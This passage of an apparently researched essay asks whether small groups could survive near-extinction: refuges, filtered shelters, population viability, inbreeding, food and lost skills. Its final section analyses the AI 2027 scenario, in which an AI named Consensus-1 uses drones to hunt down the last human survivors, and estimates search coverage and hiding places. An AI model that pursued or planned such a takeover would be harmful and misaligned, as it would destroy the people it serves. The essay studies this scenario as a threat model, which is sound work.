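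*Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) lists what a good refuge would need: isolation, food, permanent residents, enough people to found a new population, tools and seeds for rebuilding, and a way to monitor the outside world. The refuge should also be pleasant enough that people want to live there. Some requirements conflict. A secret refuge, for example, is safer from desperate outsiders but harder for its intended occupants to reach.

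Their ideal refuge is completely isolated from the Earth's surface, so it would have to be underground, under water or in space. An underground refuge would overheat without a way to remove waste heat, such as pipes into the surrounding rock or a site in a glacier. Stored food takes up a lot of room, so they suggest making some food chemically, which uses less energy than growing plants under lamps but might taste worse.

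Submarines already meet much of this standard, and Turchin and Green propose adapting them in stages. The cheapest step, at $1–100 million, would add more women to existing crews and put seeds, books and survival equipment on board. Converting a retired submarine into a refuge for 100–300 people would cost about $1 billion, or $3–10 million per person. Ten purpose-built submarines, each with its own island port, would cost about $200 billion. The ports are included because a strong hull helps people survive the impact of a catastrophe, but they then need somewhere to live during the contamination that follows, perhaps for many years. In their paper on islands, Turchin and Green also suggest building bunkers on remote islands, where looters and infected refugees would have trouble reaching them.

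Boyd and Wilson assessed whole countries as possible refuges in *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*. They considered only states with more than 250,000 people and no land borders, and used published data to score each one in nine areas covering its location, population, resources and society. Australia finished narrowly ahead of New Zealand and then Iceland, with the rest well behind.

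The ranking depends on how much weight each area gets, and Boyd and Wilson present it as a first demonstration of the method. The ranking also mostly leaves out how fast a government could close its borders. Large islands within a country, such as Tasmania or New Zealand's South Island, might be easier to close off.

### Beckstead's objection

According to Beckstead, a refuge makes a difference only if the catastrophe happens, the people in the refuge survive it, and they can then help civilisation recover in a way that nobody outside could. He thinks most proposed catastrophes fail the second or third condition.

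Few disasters would leave only the people in a refuge alive. Some are too big for a refuge to withstand. A hostile AI, for example, would probably have little trouble destroying one. Others, such as earthquakes and hurricanes, leave most of the world intact. A third group, including extreme climate change, damages the environment for so long that a refuge would not solve the problem. Beckstead identifies two that might leave only the people in a refuge alive, a pandemic engineered to kill everyone and a nuclear weapon built to spread long-lived radioactive cobalt, but he doubts both.

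His main doubt about building refuges for a pandemic is that uncontacted peoples and submarine crews already serve as refuges. A new one would therefore help only if it survived a disease that reached all of these groups. Its stores would also be tiny compared with the grain, livestock and tools left elsewhere after a collapse.

Turchin and Green reply that even a 1% increase in the chance of survival is worth considering, given what is at stake. They also report Jebari's suggestion that refuges could pass on culture and give scattered survivors somewhere to gather. Beckstead partly agrees, saying that after a very bad pandemic, people in a refuge might be the only organised group with food, equipment and the right skills in one place. They might also be better able than hunter-gatherers to rebuild an advanced technological society, if modern science and industry depended on unusual cultural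 conditions.

These arguments support refuges more strongly as a way to recover from a collapse than as a way to prevent extinction. A refuge prevents extinction only if its people live and everyone else dies. If there were a 2% chance that a pandemic killed every other group, a refuge that survived half of those cases would provide Turchin and Green's extra 1%. If the chance were 0.02%, the refuge would add only 0.01%. Beckstead's objection relies on other people surviving without a refuge, so it supports the survivor argument.

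His objection is weaker against pathogens that live in the environment. In 2015 he mentioned that someone might engineer a pandemic to spread through animals or the environment, but he did not discuss it in detail. Distance would not protect uncontacted peoples from mirror bacteria in the air and soil, but good filters might protect people in a refuge.

### Low-cost filtered shelters

Someone hiding from a disease that spreads only between people does not need filtered air. A remote farmhouse with enough food would protect them almost as well as a filtered shelter, as long as nobody infectious came near. Recent work on filtered shelters therefore concentrates on mirror bacteria, which could also spread through the environment.

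*Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a RAND report by Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025), calculates how much protection people would need from a pathogen that grows outdoors. It assumes that outdoor air contains an average of 10,000 microbes per cubic metre during the first year and that inhaling one microbe causes infection. An adult breathes about one cubic metre of air an hour, or 8,760 a year, so an unprotected person would inhale almost 88 million microbes. Filters and masks would therefore have to cut exposure by a factor of about 100 million.

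One proposed shelter would keep its air pressure high so that leaks flow outwards, the reverse of a high-security laboratory, which keeps pressure low so that leaks flow inwards. It would have inner rooms with filtered air where people could eat and sleep without masks. Water and food in sealed containers would stay clean, and cooking would make other food safe, though the shelter's designers are not certain that these methods would be enough.

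The target still allows the average person to inhale 0.88 microbes over the year. Patel and colleagues expect that this would infect fewer than half of essential workers. If microbes arrive at random, however, about 58% of people would inhale at least one. A country might keep running with the rest, but a refuge for 50 would lose about 29 people, so it would need a much stricter standard.

*A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as $10,000* (2024), by a shelter designer who posts as Benevolent_Rain, describes an inflatable plastic room inside a garage or barn, with a fan pushing in air through several filters in a row. The surrounding building shields the room from strong gusts, which could force outside air in through small gaps. The designer assumes that outside air carries 10 million microbes per cubic metre, a level measured in dust storms, so a shelter for four would have to filter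 about a trillion a year. To keep the chance of even one getting in that year to 1%, the filters could let through no more than one in 100 trillion.

This target is a million times stricter than RAND's, mostly because it is based on far more microbes outside and a much lower accepted risk. In theory, four good filters in a row could meet it. A commenter on *Last line of defense*, a related post on the forum LessWrong, notes that high-grade air filters stop 99.97% of particles even at the size they catch least well. Four of these would let through about one particle in 120 trillion, if each worked equally well on the particles that passed through the one before. In tests on plutonium dust at Los Alamos, however, filters in series let through one particle in a trillion on average, and one in ten billion at worst. At those rates, between one and 100 microbes would enter the shelter each year.

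The materials would cost $46,400 for six people, or $7,733 each. That excludes labour and assumes a roomier version for six costs no more than the one for four. With only four people, the same list comes to $11,000 each, which is still far cheaper than a submarine. The designer had founded a company to sell the shelters, but wrote in December 2024 that the design had yet to be built. In 2025, RAND's main recommendation for this kind of threat was to build and test prototypes (Patel and colleagues).

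*The four pillars* describes an even cheaper approach. People might make air filters from household insulation, blow air through them with furnace fans and disinfect surfaces with a chemical made from salt water. An ordinary group would aim to convert a building within two weeks and cut exposure by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. The paper calls this speculative and suggests spending $5–10 million a year to find out by the end of 2027 whether it works. In RAND's first-year conditions, someone behind the best of these home-made filters would inhale nearly 900 microbes. The filters would be useful only if the air were much cleaner than in those conditions, or if it took many microbes to infect someone.

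### When to come out

How well a family group of 20 would fare in a shelter with a year's food depends on how long the danger outside lasts.

If the pandemic lasts three months, a group with a year's food has nine months' supply to spare, and the main risk is coming out too early. But the group can't wait until the food runs out, because crops take months to grow. If it goes in during October in the northern hemisphere, it should come out in spring, with about six months of food left, to plant for an autumn harvest. If it goes in during May, the next planting season arrives just as the food runs out, so the group will have to live on what it finds until the harvest. That may be possible, because a pandemic that killed nearly everyone would leave plenty of tinned food and grain behind.

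If the danger lasts two years, a group of 20 people with one year's food will run out halfway through. Half rations would be close to starvation, but a second year's supply isn't hard to store. At 2,100 calories a day, a person needs about 220 kg of dry food a year, so the group would need another 4.4 tonnes. The extra food would probably save them, but they would have to buy it beforehand, without knowing whether they would need it.

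If the danger never ended, stored food would eventually run out. The group would need to grow or make food without letting in the pathogen, find a treatment, or accept the risk of going outside.

People in the shelter would not know at first which of these cases they were in. They would need to know how the disease spreads, how long people remain infectious, and whether it survives in animals, water or soil. If it spreads only between people, strangers are the main danger and an empty valley is likely to be safe within months, but if it survives in soil, the valley could be as dangerous as a city. A radio would help the group find out, and listening would not reveal their location. With the right equipment and someone trained to use it, they could also test the air and water outside.

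People in a refuge could send out a volunteer to see whether he fell ill, but they would learn little if he stayed well. If the monthly risk of fatal infection is q, his chance of surviving a year is (1 − q)^12, which is still about 5% when q is 22%. His survival would rule out a much higher risk, but not one that would soon kill most of the group. If the disease takes years to cause symptoms, he could also look healthy long after catching it.

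Radio reports from 100 people who had lived outside for a year would be far better evidence, because they would cover 1,200 person-months of exposure. If none of them had died, a monthly risk above about 0.25% would be unlikely. But people who had been outside throughout might have survived because they were immune, so the group should give more weight to people who had also sheltered and had come out earlier.

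People in a refuge could reduce the risk of leaving by coming out in stages. A few could live in a separate building nearby and grow food while the rest waited inside. The first group would have to stay out until the others were confident that it was safe to mix, and everyone would have to agree to this before the doors opened.

### Living behind filters permanently

A shelter that only has to last a year can run on stored filters, fuel and spare parts. Permanent residents would have to replace all of these and bring up children inside. Even a small yearly risk of failure would accumulate. A shelter with a 5% chance of a fatal leak each year would have only an 8% chance of lasting fifty years.

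The outdoor air might also become more contaminated over time. Patel and colleagues assume that the pathogen eventually reaches a million microbes per cubic metre, a hundred times its first-year average. Anyone staying for a second year would then need about a hundred times more protection. The best protective suit that Benevolent_Rain found cuts exposure by a factor of about 50,000. Someone wearing it would inhale, on average, one microbe every five hours outside at RAND's first-year level, and one every three minutes at the higher level. People could not farm or repair machinery outdoors under those conditions, although they might manage if there were seasons or places with much cleaner air.

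People have lived in sealed spaces for years, but always with outside help. David Vetter, an American boy born without a working immune system, lived in sterile rooms and plastic enclosures for 12 years while hospital staff and his family supplied everything he needed. Eight people lived in Biosphere 2, a sealed greenhouse complex in Arizona, for two years starting in 1991 and grew most of their own food. Oxygen fell from about 21% of the air to 14%, and the managers had to pump in more. A shelter that filters outside air would avoid that problem, but its residents would have no one to help when something broke.

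The RAND plan also relies on help. Its shelters need to last at least a year because the team assumes medicines could be available by then if enough essential workers survived. Those workers would also have to keep supplying food and power in the meantime, and a single refuge of 100 people could not do all that. Benevolent_Rain likewise doubts that people could simply wait for mirror bacteria to go away, and sees shelters as a way to keep more people alive while others work on making the outside habitable again.

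## How many survivors are enough

A family group of 20 that survived the pandemic in a shelter could still die out within a lifetime if its members had too few children, lost their only boat in a storm or failed to bring in a harvest.

Published estimates of the smallest group that could found a lasting population range from 22 people to 44,000. They vary widely mainly because researchers set different standards. A group just large enough to survive the next thirty years may be far too small to stay healthy for centuries.

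### What makes a population viable

A minimum viable population is the smallest population that has a given chance of surviving for a given time. The biologist Mark Shaffer, who introduced the idea in 1981, set the threshold at a 99% chance of surviving for 1,000 years. He chose both figures "tentatively and arbitrarily", as Flather, Hayward and colleagues note in *Minimum viable populations* (2011). Later researchers more often accepted a 5% risk of extinction over 50 to 100 years.

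The choice of survival probability and time span makes a large difference. If the risk is the same every year, a 99% chance of lasting 1,000 years means a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 100,000. A 90% chance of lasting 100 years allows a yearly risk of about 1 in 950, about a hundred times higher, so a much smaller population might be enough.

Many conservationists use the 50/500 rule, a shortcut from 1980. It calls for an effective population size of at least 50 to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term, and 500 to keep enough genetic diversity to adapt in the long term. The effective size is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic diversity as fast as the real one. It is usually much smaller than the head count, because some individuals never breed and others have many offspring. In wild populations it averages 10–20% of the head count, according to ConservationBytes'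 *We’re sorry, but 50/500 is still too few* (2014). At that ratio, the rule calls for 250–500 individuals in the short term and 2,500–5,000 in the long term.

Studies of extinction risk have produced similar numbers. *Minimum viable population size* (Traill, Bradshaw and Brook, 2007) collected published estimates for 212 species and adjusted them all to one standard, a 99% chance of lasting 40 generations, or about 1,000 years for humans. The median was 4,169 individuals for all species and 3,876 for the 95 mammals. If the original study had ignored both inbreeding and catastrophes, the adjustment multiplied its estimate by about five to allow for them. *Pragmatic population viability targets in a rapidly changing world* (Traill, Brook and colleagues, 2010) recommended at least 5,000 adults as a general target.

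Flather and his co-authors argue that no single number fits every species. Even after the adjustment, estimates ranged from 395 to 44,259 for the grizzly bear and from 630 to 11,919 for the mountain gorilla. They also objected that some of the data came from populations already in such steep decline that they would soon die out whatever their starting size. *Minimum viable population sizes and global extinction risk are unrelated* (Brook, Traill and Bradshaw, 2006) modelled 1,198 species and found a median minimum viable population of 1,181 by the 40-generation standard. When Flather's team kept only the fairly stable populations, the median fell to 355.

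Brook, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Minimum viable population size*, replied that they agreed there was no magic number and had never claimed one. Flather's team answered in *A general target for MVPs* (2011) that the data did not support 5,000 as a general target either. The two sides partly agree, because Flather's team also suspected that most species need several populations totalling thousands to last.

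Both sides' thresholds describe animals whose numbers stay low for a long time, often because something is still killing them, rather than people who have just survived a pandemic. Human survivors with empty farmland around them could increase their numbers enough to escape the danger within a few generations. Conservation targets also set a higher standard than this question requires. A group of 50 with an even chance of lasting would fail every conservation target, but it would still be a strong reason to doubt that a pandemic would leave no one alive.

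### Inbreeding

People in a small closed group eventually have children with relatives, however carefully they choose, because everyone is related. Geneticists measure this with the inbreeding coefficient, the chance that a person's two copies of a gene both come from a single copy in one ancestor. It is 25% for the child of a brother and sister, 6.25% for the child of first cousins and 1.6% for the child of second cousins. In a population with a constant effective size of Ne, the average after t generations is

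1 − (1 − 1/(2Ne))^t.

| Effective size | After 1 generation | After 10 generations | After 40 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.5% | 22% | 64% |
| 50 | 1% | 10% | 33% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 1% | 4% |

After ten generations, or about 250 years, the average person in a population with an effective size of 20 would be nearly as inbred as the child of a brother and sister.

That would harm the population but probably not end it. Studies of first-cousin marriages found roughly 3.5 extra deaths before adulthood for every 100 births. If deaths rise in proportion to inbreeding, a coefficient of 22% would mean about 13 extra deaths per 100 births. More people would also be infertile or have inherited diseases. The group could bear these losses if it had many births, but not if it was barely replacing itself.

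The formula also holds only if the group stays small, and fast early growth would limit inbreeding. If a group started with an effective size of 20 and doubled every generation, its inbreeding coefficient after ten generations would be about 5% instead of 22%, because nearly all the inbreeding would build up in the first few generations.

An uneven balance of the sexes reduces the effective size. With M men and F women who have children, and chance alone deciding how many each has,

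Ne = 4MF/(M + F).

A group of 120 men and 15 women has an effective population size, in genetic terms, of about 53. The figure is eight for a submarine crew of 153 men and two women, and zero for an all-male winter station in Antarctica.

The formula gives the same result for 15 men and 120 women as for the crew of 120 men and 15 women, but the group with more women would be in a far better position. If every woman had five children, 120 women would have 600 and 15 women would have 75. The crew would therefore shrink by almost half in one generation, even if every child lived. The number of women young enough to have children is often a better guide to a group's prospects than its total size.

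### Why estimates for space settlers differ

Most estimates for humans come from studies of space travel, because a crew on a long voyage would also be isolated for generations. The anthropologist John Moore proposed 150–180 people for a journey of about 200 years, according to the University of Florida's *Distant space travel better conducted as family affair* (2002). *Computing the minimal crew* (Marin and Beluffi, 2018) gives 98 for a journey of 6,300 years. Cameron Smith, another anthropologist, gave a range of 14,000 to 44,000 in *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (2014). Two models of Mars settlements gave much lower figures than Smith's. One gave 110 people for a settlement that has to make everything it needs, and *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (2023) gave 22 for a settlement with regular deliveries.

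| Estimate | People | Period | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars with deliveries | 22 | 28 years | numbers never stay below 10 for more than 18 months |
| Marin and Beluffi | 98 | 6,300 years | all 100 simulated crews arrive, with no inbreeding |
| Mars without deliveries | 110 | no fixed limit | enough working hours to produce everything |
| Moore | 150–180 | 200 years | about ten possible spouses for each person |
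| Smith | 14,000–44,000 | 150 years | good health, even after a severe catastrophe |

Moore wanted everyone to have a choice of at least ten possible spouses within three years of their own age. This is a social standard, and people with no alternative could accept far fewer. He also wanted the crew to set out as young, childless couples and have children late, which would slow the turnover of generations. Marin's *HERITAGE* (2017) describes ETHNOPOP, the program Moore used for his calculations, and introduces Marin's own program.

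Marin and Beluffi's program simulates each crew member year by year, with births, deaths and accidents determined by chance. Under their strictest rules, no crew with fewer than 14 couples completed the journey. Crews of 50 succeeded about half the time, and crews of 68 or more succeeded in at least 94% of runs. All 100 runs with 98 people succeeded, which is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%.

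Many of the failures came from the program's ban on all inbreeding, which could make a crew die out because nobody had a permitted partner. Survivors would be unlikely to follow such a rule. When the researchers allowed inbreeding coefficients of up to 10%, which permits marriages between first cousins, crews of 60 reached their destination without trouble. The ban therefore makes 98 too high a minimum for desperate people. But the program also assumes that the crew never runs out of food, and it leaves out new mutations and the random loss of genes, all of which may make the figure too low.

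In the same simulation program, a large starting population helped little when there were too few births. Marin and Beluffi ran it with an average of two children per woman, born when she was between 35 and 40. A crew of 150 died out in about a tenth of the journey. A crew of 14,000, the bottom of Smith's range, died out after about 1,300 years. Some women were infertile and some children died young, so two births per woman could not replace everyone. Crews survived under rules that allowed more births when numbers were low and let women have children a few years earlier.

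The estimate of 110 is based on work time, not genetics. It compares the hours that settlers have for work with the hours they need to produce air, water, food, power, metals and buildings. A larger group can share a workshop or a water system, so each person has less to do. In the model, 110 people is the smallest group that can finish the work in the time available. Survivors on Earth would not have to produce air and would have plenty of abandoned tools, so they could manage with fewer people. But very small groups would still be short of time, since five adults can hardly farm, nurse the sick, look after children and repair a roof in the same week.

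Smith's figure is so much higher because he was planning a voyage that people would choose to make. He recommended 40,000 people, with an effective population size of 23,400, so that they would stay healthy and genetically diverse through at least one severe catastrophe. "Do you want to just squeak by, with barely what you can get?" he asked in a talk quoted by *Want to Colonize an Alien Planet?* Survivors of a pandemic would have to make do with however many people were left. Marin and Beluffi say that Smith did not simulate any voyages, but they credit him with covering genetic effects that their own program ignores.

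### Populations that began with very few people

Some real populations started with far fewer people than most of these estimates. About 27 people settled Pitcairn in 1790. Only six of the mutineers had children there, with at most a dozen women, which gives an effective population size of no more than 16. Even so, the population doubled about every 23 years, reaching more than 190 by 1856.

Tristan da Cunha's people descend mainly from about 15 founders, most of whom arrived in the 19th century. Researchers found signs of asthma in around half of the islanders and traced its inheritance to a few of the founders. The community has still lasted for two centuries, though ships called for much of that time, as they did at Pitcairn, and some brought new settlers.

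The Polynesians who settled New Zealand in about 1300 are a better comparison for survivors who would have to live entirely on their own. Genetic studies estimate that between 50 and 230 women were among the founders. When James Cook arrived in 1769, there were around 100,000 Māori. If 400 people founded the population, it grew by only a little over 1% a year. The founders were skilled sailors and gardeners who brought crops and dogs with them, and they found large flightless birds that were easy to hunt. A submarine crew would have much less experience of living off the land.

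A population can also stay fairly small for centuries and then grow very large. *Genome-wide data from medieval German Jews* estimates that Ashkenazi Jews had an effective size of about 1,560 for some 20 generations, starting about 1,000 years ago. Their descendants now number in the millions, although they carry certain inherited diseases, such as Tay–Sachs, more often than other people do. However, the medieval population lived among much larger ones and could trade with them.

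A more dramatic example is disputed. *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck* (2023) uses the genomes of 3,154 living people to estimate that human ancestors numbered only about 1,280 breeding individuals for about 117,000 years, from 930,000 to 813,000 years ago. The New York Times (2023) reported that outside experts doubted the new statistical method. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024) concluded in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya* that the result was probably a statistical artefact. The signal appears in African populations but not in others, which is strange if everyone alive descends from the same few ancestors. If the bottleneck was real, it shows that a population of that size can last for thousands of generations. The survivor argument does not depend on it, because it would be little evidence about whether 50 people could do the same.

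These successes are a biased sample. Historians and geneticists know about the founders because their descendants are still alive. A canoe-load of people who reached an empty island and died out after forty years might leave only a few hearths.

### Births and bad luck

A population replaces itself if each woman has, on average, one daughter who grows up. The number of births this takes depends on how many children survive. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) works through an example in which half of all babies are girls, 95% of girls reach adulthood and 90% of those women have children. Each mother then needs

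1 / (0.5 × 0.95 × 0.9) = 2.34 births.

Survivors without modern medicine would lose many more children. In most societies before the 19th century, nearly half of all children died before adulthood. With 50% survival, the same calculation gives 4.4 births per mother. Women who marry young and use no contraception often have six or more children, so the population could still grow, though slowly. Survivors could also save many children just by boiling water, washing their hands before a delivery and keeping sewage away from wells, which people before the 19th century generally did not know to do.

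Childbirth would be dangerous for the mothers too. Without modern care, roughly one birth in 100 kills the mother. If five women had six children each, the chance that at least one of the women would die in childbirth would be about 26%. The group would then lose any later children she might have had. A trained midwife would help such a group more than almost any other specialist.

Even a population with enough births on average can die out by bad luck. Let m be the average number of daughters per woman who grow up, and suppose that the number varies randomly from one woman to the next. The chance q that one woman's female line eventually dies out is the smallest solution of

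q = e^(−m × (1 − q)).

If a group starts with k women whose family lines survive or die out independently, the chance that every line dies out is q^k, where q is the chance that any one line does. If half of children survive and 90% of women have children, the average number of surviving daughters per woman, m, is 1.35 with six births per mother and 1.125 with five.

| Women at the start | Chance of dying out with five births per mother | Chance of dying out with six births per mother |
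|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 53% |
| 5 | 30% | 4% |
| 10 | 9% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 0.8% | less than 0.01% |

The first few women and one extra child per family make the greatest difference to the population's survival. With 4.4 births or fewer, m is at most one, so the population will eventually die out whatever its starting size, though a large one may take many generations.

These figures are too optimistic because they assume that misfortune strikes each family independently, when a fire or a failed crop hits everyone at once. In 1885, 15 men from Tristan da Cunha rowed out to meet a passing ship and drowned, leaving only about four adult men on the island. The community survived, but a second accident of that size could have ended it. A small group can reduce this danger by never sending most of its young adults on the same trip.

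A few bad years can also leave a shortage of young adults that appears only much later. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* gives an example in which a population of 1,000 shrinks by only 1.7% at first, but two decades later 25% fewer people turn 20. This would happen if births fell by a quarter for five years. The remaining young adults in a group of 1,000 could probably cope, but in a group of 30, the only woman born in a given year might have no partner near her age.

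### Feeding the survivors

In 2020 the researcher Luisa Rodriguez asked whether a collapse of civilisation would lead to human extinction within decades. She considered three cases, in which 50%, 90% and 99.99% of humanity died. The third also involved damage to infrastructure and the climate. She thought extinction was unlikely in all three, though she was less confident about the third. One of her reasons was that the survivors would inherit enough food and equipment to give them time to learn to live without industry.

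A pandemic that killed nearly everyone would leave the survivors with far more grain than they could eat before it spoiled. The world keeps roughly 800 million tonnes in storage, and the 820,000 survivors of a disease that killed 99.99% of people would need about 180,000 tonnes a year. That is more than 4,000 years' supply, though damp, insects and rats would spoil most of it much sooner. Dry grain in sealed containers can keep for many years, so a group living near a well-built silo could survive several failed harvests while it learned to farm.

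Fifty people farming by hand would need about 15 hectares of wheat if each ate 220 kg of grain a year. This assumes yields from before modern fertilisers, when a hectare often produced about a tonne and farmers kept around a quarter of it for seed. Wheat from a silo will usually sprout if it is only a few years old. Maize is less reliable because most commercial varieties are hybrids, whose seeds grow into weaker plants.

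About a quarter of the world's workers are in agriculture, and many of them farm small plots with few machines. If a disease left survivors at random, hundreds of thousands of people would be alive, and a good share of them would know how to grow food. This would not help a submarine crew that came ashore alone, or a city-dweller in a rich country who might have no experienced farmer left nearby. Their best chance would be to settle beside a large stock of food and start planting long before it ran out.

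Some salvaged goods would last far longer than others. Petrol begins to go stale within months and may be unusable after a year or two, so survivors would need to use it early. Solar panels can work for decades, though their batteries wear out sooner. Many medicines remain effective past their expiry dates, but insulin doesn't keep for long without refrigeration. Knives, ploughs, cooking pots and roofing would last for generations, and the steel from one abandoned car park would supply a village blacksmith for a lifetime. Because so few people would share them, survivors would have more tools each than any earlier farmers.

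This favourable outlook depends on survivors being able to grow food. If mirror bacteria or a nuclear winter also destroyed crops, they would have to live on stored food that would eventually spoil, with no harvest to replace it.

### Losing skills

A small group could survive its first decades on salvaged tools and then forget how to replace them. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that Tasmanians lost skills after rising seas separated the island from the Australian mainland roughly 10,000 years ago. Several thousand people lived there without known outside contact until Europeans arrived, and by then they had a much simpler set of tools than mainland Australians. Their ancestors had made bone tools and eaten fish, but both disappeared from the archaeological record some 3,000 years before Europeans arrived.

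In a 2004 paper, Henrich explained these losses with a model of learning. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most learners fall short, but occasionally one does better than the teacher. A larger group has more learners, and therefore more chances of an improvement. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is

−α + β × (0.577 + ln N),

where N is the number of learners, α is how far the typical copy falls short and β is how much copies vary. The group loses skill if N is below e^(α/β − 0.577). For a fairly simple skill with α five times β, the threshold is about 83 learners. If α is eight times β, it is nearly 1,700. A village might therefore keep making rope but forget how to make glass.

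Critics reject both the model and the history. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that the Tasmanians' tools suited their environment, and that hunter-gatherers' way of life explains the complexity of their tools better than population size does. Krist Vaesen and colleagues reviewed the wider evidence in 2016 and found little support for a general link between population size and complex technology. But when Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten Pacific island societies in 2010, they found that larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones.

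Whoever is right about the tools, the Tasmanians survived in isolation for about 10,000 years. British colonists nearly destroyed them in the 19th century through violence and disease, but their descendants still live on the island. Losing fish hooks and bone needles made the Tasmanians poorer but did not wipe them out. So Henrich's theory is a much stronger argument that a small group could not rebuild industry than that it could not survive.

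Unlike the Tasmanians, survivors of a pandemic would also have books. A manual can preserve a technique that nobody in the group has practised, as long as someone can still read it. But written instructions for delivering a breech baby or tempering a blade are a poor substitute for a teacher. The group would do well to have its few experts train apprentices at once, in case an expert dies in an accident.

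### Small colonies that failed

The many small colonies that have disappeared usually had more trouble with supplies than with inbreeding. About 100 Mexican soldiers and family members were living on Clipperton, a nearly bare Pacific atoll, when the Mexican Revolution interrupted their deliveries in 1914. Scurvy and other hardships killed most of them. An American warship found only 11 women and children alive in 1917.

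Polynesians lived on Henderson Island, a small coral island near Pitcairn, for several centuries. It had little fresh water and no good stone for tools, so they relied on trade with Pitcairn and the larger island of Mangareva. The trade ended around 1500, and within a century or so nobody was left on Henderson. The Polynesians on Pitcairn also disappeared, long before the mutineers arrived. Archaeologists cannot say whether the last inhabitants of either island died there or sailed away.

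The Norse colony in Greenland was much larger, with perhaps 2,000 people at its height, and lasted for more than 400 years. It vanished in the 15th century, after the climate cooled and fewer ships came from Norway. Some settlers may have gone back to Iceland. Inuit groups, who had better ways of hunting seals through the ice, survived in Greenland through the same period. So a few hundred people may do better in a place than 2,000 if their way of life suits it better.

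These failures are strong evidence against staying on a marginal island or at a polar station, but weaker evidence about a group that can move. Settlers in Greenland could not take over the best farmland in Europe, because other people owned it. After a pandemic that killed nearly everyone, much of the world's best land would have no owner, but survivors would need to reach it, and it would have to be free of infection.

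### Finding other survivors

Groups too small to survive alone could still succeed by joining up. If 99.99% of people died, a metropolitan area of 30 million would have about 3,000 survivors. If 99.9999% died, it would have 30, of whom seven or eight would probably be women aged 15 to 49. By the earlier calculation, a group with seven such women would have a 19% chance of eventually dying out with five births per mother, and about 1% with six. This assumes that all 30 survivors find one another across the metropolitan area.

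Survivors could find each other by lighting fires on tall buildings, which would be visible for many kilometres at night, or by painting messages at bridges and main junctions. An amateur radio powered by a car battery and a solar panel can reach other continents in good conditions. Survivors would not need to meet at once, because a woman of 25 could probably have children for another 15 years. That leaves time to find a distant group even after the petrol has gone stale. But someone alone in a small town could face loneliness and the danger of a simple injury long before meeting anyone.

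Meeting other survivors would also be risky, because strangers might bring the disease or fight over food. A group that had stayed healthy by avoiding everyone might refuse to answer the radio.

Small communities could avoid inbreeding without merging. A common rule of thumb in population genetics is that one migrant per generation is enough to keep separate populations from drifting far apart genetically, though many geneticists recommend a few more to be safe. Sixty people could therefore keep farming their own valley, as long as someone from another community sometimes married in.

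## Hunting down the survivors

In *AI 2027*, some people survive the pathogens, and drones then kill them. The story's claim that nobody survives therefore depends on the fifth premise of the survivor argument, that nothing else kills the group, being false. Kokotajlo and his co-authors don't explain how the drones find everyone or how long it takes them.

### What it takes to kill the last people

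A pursuer has to know that survivors exist, find them, reach them, and keep its machines running without human workers.

An AI with access to every government's records could list the people its robots had not yet accounted for. But the list would leave out the Sentinelese, who are not on any register, and even bunker companies' customer files wouldn't show who had recently left for a cabin in the hills. If the AI stopped searching once it had accounted for everyone on its list, it could miss whole communities.

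A determined person can be very hard to find, even in a small area. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese army officer who did not believe that the Second World War had ended, hid in the hills of a small Philippine island until 1974. Other people lived on the island, and several search parties looked for him over nearly thirty years, though they had no drones or heat-sensing cameras.

Conservationists who remove introduced animals from islands have the most experience of killing every member of a population. Cruz and colleagues reported in 2009 that hunters had killed more than 79,000 goats on Santiago, in the Galápagos, for about $6.1 million. Killing the last 1,000 cost $2 million, or $2,000 per goat, compared with about $50 per goat for the rest. The team then spent almost $500,000 more to confirm that no goats were left. People would be harder to hunt than goats because they can work out what is happening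 and plan how to avoid it.

### The drones in the story

Consensus-1 would have far more resources than any conservation team. Factories are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. If they kept up that rate until the attack in mid-2030, they would make 18 million, or about 32 million if output doubled every year. By 2029 the American and Chinese militaries have insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers before being noticed, and bird-sized drones to hunt the insect-sized ones. The robot economy has spread to the icecaps and large parts of the ocean, so few places are far from one of its bases.

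Suppose the AI used 1% of the 32 million robots as search drones, and each searched ten square kilometres a day. Together they would cover all the land on Earth in about 47 days. They could then start again, which matters more than the speed of the first search. If G groups are hiding and each search finds a share d of those still left, the average number left after n searches is

G × (1 − d)^n.

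If drones searched for 1,000 surviving groups and found only half of the remaining groups each time, about one group would be left after ten searches. After twenty, the chance that any group was left would be about one in 1,000.

The formula assumes that a group the drones missed once is no harder to find the next time. If ten of the 1,000 groups were hidden where the drones' sensors could not detect them, those ten would survive any number of searches, so a few such hiding places would protect humanity better than thousands of ordinary ones.

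Consensus-1 also has no rival, so nobody shoots down its drones or shelters the people it is hunting. In the messier war that Kokotajlo thinks more likely, the AI would lose some drones and need others for the fighting.

### A submarine on patrol

The deep ocean is the most promising place to hide from a search. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) explains that neither optical nor radar satellites can directly detect a data centre running on the seabed, partly because sunlight fades quickly in seawater below about 30 metres. Underwater microphones might detect it, depending on the local geography. A submarine would probably be harder to find, because it is smaller and moves.

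Submarines can be hard to find even at close range. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither crew had detected the other. When the Argentine submarine San Juan sank in 2017, ships and aircraft from many countries searched for it. A private company found the wreck a year later using underwater robots.

Defence analysts disagree about how long submarines will stay this well hidden. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes an argument by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press that better sensors and more accurate weapons are making nuclear forces easier to destroy, and that robotics and AI could let an enemy track them in real time. Others argue that networks of uncrewed boats, submarines and aircraft could put missile submarines at risk. In 2020, researchers at the Australian National University judged that submarines would probably become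 detectable by the 2050s, whatever navies did to hide them. The 2050s are two decades after the attack in *AI 2027*, but the AIs in that story make decades of technical progress in months.

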